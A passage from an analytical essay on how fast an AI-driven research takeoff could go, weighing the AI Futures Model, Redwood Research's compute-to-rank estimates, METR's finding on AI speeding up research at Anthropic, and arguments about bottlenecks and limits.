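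How far a takeoff goes also depends on how much better software could get. To estimate this limit, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also add cases in which software reaches its limits early, which the author didn't discuss in the reply.

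### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the return to quality more directly in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model divides AI research into coding, which carries out experiments, and *research taste*, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less as computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck, but better taste keeps helping because it makes each experiment more valuable.

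The fastest takeoffs in this model usually come from a "taste-only singularity", in which taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and taste grows as A^m, this happens when m is greater than β. The exponent m plays the role of q. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of simulations with the parameter values that Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, chose in December 2025.

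The model estimates the value of research taste from differences among people. One parameter, whose value was 3.7, measures how many times as much the best researcher at an AI company gets out of the same experiments as the median one. The model assumes roughly that each further gap of the same size multiplies the value by 3.7 again, up to a limit. An AI system two gaps above the best researcher would then get about 14 times as much out of each experiment as that researcher. The supporting evidence includes a survey with 12 responses, in which the value of taste seemed to rise about as steeply near the top of the human range as over the upper half as a whole. The survey can't show whether this continues above the human range.

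AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly:

- **December 2025.** Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them partly because AI could also automate the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out.
- **April 2026.** According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
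- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time it takes to retrain a model with each new set of algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the value of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, and the parameter for how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, because of early results from a test of research taste.
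- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

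They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The group doesn't yet know why the model was wrong. A model that assigned so little probability to the observed outcome may also be wrong about what comes next, so February 2027 is less reliable than the agreement among several methods on roughly 2027 or 2028. Those methods aren't fully independent, though, because they share some evidence, including METR's report.

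The November figures are mostly about when AI will match the best researchers, and much less about how quickly the value of taste would rise after that.

### A 20-fold rise in rank

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tackles the return to quality more concretely. Redwood Research is an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The essay suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide all of the following at once:

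- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold better rank among human professionals

A 20-fold rise in rank takes the 1,000th-best software engineer to 50th. Once an AI is already the best, further rises are measured against a larger, imagined population. Another 20-fold rise makes it as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths.

The essay applies this to a takeoff, and its median guess is six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. The takeoff starts with 20,000 AI researchers, each running at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human. A year later there would be 20 million, each running at 200 times human speed and ranking about a million-fold above the best person in typical research fields.

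For abilities well above the human range, Redwood Research prefers a rule of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, where a standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession vary. The two rules diverge quickly because very high ranks are close together on a bell curve. In a field of two million people, the best is about five standard deviations above the median, and the best person on a million Earths would be only about two standard deviations higher. Under Redwood's rule, the AI would be about six standard deviations above the best person in the field after the same year.

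The evidence for the size of the steps comes from several sources:

- GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.
- OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation over the last in contests of programming and school maths, and each step probably took about ten times the compute.
- A training run of AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in Go.
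- The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests two to six.

Only the Go figure comes from a system that passed the best humans. It compares moments within one training run, and Redwood Research notes that such comparisons can make progress look misleadingly fast. The exam figures come from tests with a maximum score and mostly measure performance within the human range. They include gains of 0.5 standard deviations on a school admissions test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The range of one to six therefore summarizes this evidence better than 1.2 does.

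A rank also says nothing about how much more research a better researcher produces. Combining Redwood Research's rule with AI Futures Project's value for taste fills that gap. Keep λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, and suppose that quality multiplies progress directly. Redwood Research puts the gap between a median AI company employee and the best few at about three standard deviations, and the August value makes that gap worth a factor of 4. For each tenfold gain in software:

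| Standard deviations gained | Speed-up from more and faster copies | Speed-up from quality | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 | Growth slows |
| 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Growth stays level |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | Growth accelerates |

Improvements become four times as hard to find with each tenfold gain, so the combined speed-up has to exceed 4 for growth to accelerate. The threshold of 1.6 standard deviations is well within the uncertainty of the evidence. Redwood Research's preferred figure would be just below the threshold, but a slightly lower β would put it above.

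### What the doubled pace at Anthropic implies

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

A twofold speed-up may require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in stages:

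1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If better algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If both matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that, about four to nine times. (This is the growth model with λ = 0.5.)
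3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so output must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. That brings the figure to about ten.

Anthropic employees informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. If it is right, large gains in research labour are already producing much smaller gains in progress. A takeoff would then need an enormous increase in labour, through more or better AI copies.

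Two critics explain the acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. To make progress 2.5 times as fast with the same compute, labour has to rise 5.3-fold, but if compute also rises 2.5-fold, labour has to rise only 2.5-fold. After allowing for the growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

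METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate budget, so this objection remains open. Tadepalli's argument is weaker where it infers what Anthropic did from what the company had reason to do.

Another objection, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025 because of a one-off improvement that could have reached OpenAI earlier, in which case the speedup wouldn't feed on itself. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models, and hardly anyone credits AI assistance for that. The argument appears in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong. It fits Lorica's report that the acceleration falls from twofold to 1.4-fold when METR includes other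 companies' models.

METR may have good answers to these objections, but outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence supports a real acceleration more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of AI's share of it.

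Forecasters have reacted strongly anyway. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

### The case for large returns beyond the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic argument for large returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself, and looks to human evolution for evidence. A human brain has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people can do far more than four times as much with theirs. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if bigger or better-organised brains had brought sharply diminishing returns, natural selection should have stopped favouring them. Instead, hominid brains kept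 growing for millions of years.

This is reasonable evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way up to human level, but weaker evidence about returns above it. Natural selection can favor extra intelligence because it helps in outwitting rivals and leaving more surviving children, even if it would do little for research. Also, much of what people can do today comes from culture that built up over thousands of years with almost no change in brain size.

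Yudkowsky also argues that quantity can't easily replace quality. His example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. However, the game was close, and the crowd played far better than its average member would have alone. The game therefore supports a value of q above zero but doesn't show that more copies are useless.

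Differences between researchers provide more relevant evidence. Redwood Research points out that the best scientists at an AI company seem to make much better use of computing power than the median one. If returns were running out near the top of the human range, the best researchers should be only slightly more productive than very good ones. Redwood therefore expects returns to continue at least slightly beyond the human range, but accepts that they could fall steeply just above it.

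### Limits in tasks, experiments and everything else

Sceptics expect less, partly because many tasks have limits, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about forecasting and persuasion. If a research problem has a best possible solution and good researchers already come close to it, even a far more capable AI can't add much. The Connect Four networks described earlier reached such a limit.

The main reply is that a ceiling on one task need not limit a system that can choose its tasks. A Connect Four network can only play Connect Four, but an AI researcher who finds that better training data no longer helps can work on network design, the use of reasoning time or chip efficiency instead. Redwood Research argues more generally that AI systems may have many ways to pursue their goals, so a limit in one field might not constrain them much.

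This reply is persuasive about individual tasks, where intelligence is valuable because it finds the approach with the most room for improvement. It fails when every approach has the same bottleneck. In AI research, the most plausible shared bottleneck is computing power for experiments, since even an excellent researcher often can't tell whether an idea works without trying it.

How much this matters depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output starts at 1, and researchers get ten times as much done with the same computing power:

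| How labour and experiments combine | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the square root of labour × compute | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Output is the harmonic mean of the two | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In both formulas, labour and compute are equally important at the start, and doubling both doubles output. Yet the two formulas lead to completely different takeoff forecasts. Cotra and Tadepalli both use the kind of formula in the first row. If the second formula is closer to the truth, extra copies of an AI researcher would soon add almost nothing to output.

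Better taste partly gets around this limit because researchers learn more from each experiment. If a model needs half as many experiments to learn the same thing, the company using it has in effect doubled its experiment compute. *TasteVal* found that the best model already needs less than half as much compute as the best human expert on well-defined tasks. AI companies could also shift towards research that needs more thought and fewer experiments, which is one reason Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the forecasting model predicts. But taste can't remove the limit entirely, because even a researcher who always picked the best experiment would still have to run it.

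Other delays come from outside research. A company has to retrain its model before it benefits from a new algorithm, and physical work such as building a chip factory takes years. If a quarter of the time in each development cycle can't be shortened, even infinitely fast research would make the cycle only four times as fast. Brendan Halstead, another author of the AI Futures Model, therefore gives a 25% chance that unknown delays of this kind will make the stage after automated coding last at least six months.

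Developers can shorten some of these delays, but with tradeoffs. Redwood Research expects companies to shorten training runs during a takeoff to fit in more generations, which favours smaller models. Some slow steps, such as chip research and production, may also speed up the slower takeoffs. Halstead thinks that accounting for AI's help with these two steps would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

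AI could change a great deal even without large returns above expert level. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't require AI to have superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, which now looks late next to the newer forecasts. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. The sceptics' arguments therefore support a slower takeoff more strongly than a small one.

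### How a misread plateau biases a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know whether q is closer to 0 or 0.4 will probably look at how much better AI systems get at tasks once they pass the experts. When the score goes flat, the forecast depends on the explanation:

| Real cause of the flat score | Mistaken explanation | Effect on the takeoff forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capped scale, wrong answer keys or easy questions | Better systems gain little at this task | Too slow and too small |
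| Each gain needs much more compute | No further gain is possible | Too small |
| Each gain needs much more compute | The test is hiding steady progress | Too fast |
| The task has a nearby optimum | The test is hiding steady progress | Too fast and too large |
| The task has a nearby optimum | All research is close to its limit | Too slow and too small |

In the worked case, someone who mistakes a flaw in the test for a limit of the task will set q at 0 when it is really 0.4, and will expect six tenfold improvements to take 11.5 years instead of 3.6. The opposite mistake, setting q at 0.4 when it is really 0, swaps the two figures.

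A capped test can also distort the estimate of λ/β. If developers keep doing more research while the measured gains shrink towards zero, improvements seem to be getting harder to find even if they aren't. The forecaster then underestimates both λ/β and q, and each error makes the takeoff look slower.

An unbounded scale can push the forecast the other way. Ratings of Go programs have risen by thousands of points, but a program's expected lead over a professional may hardly have grown for years. Someone who converted those rating points directly into research output would greatly overestimate q. The August update from Lifland and colleagues moved most of its weight away from METR's time horizon for a similar reason. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers, which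 is harder to measure but closer to the quantity in the model.
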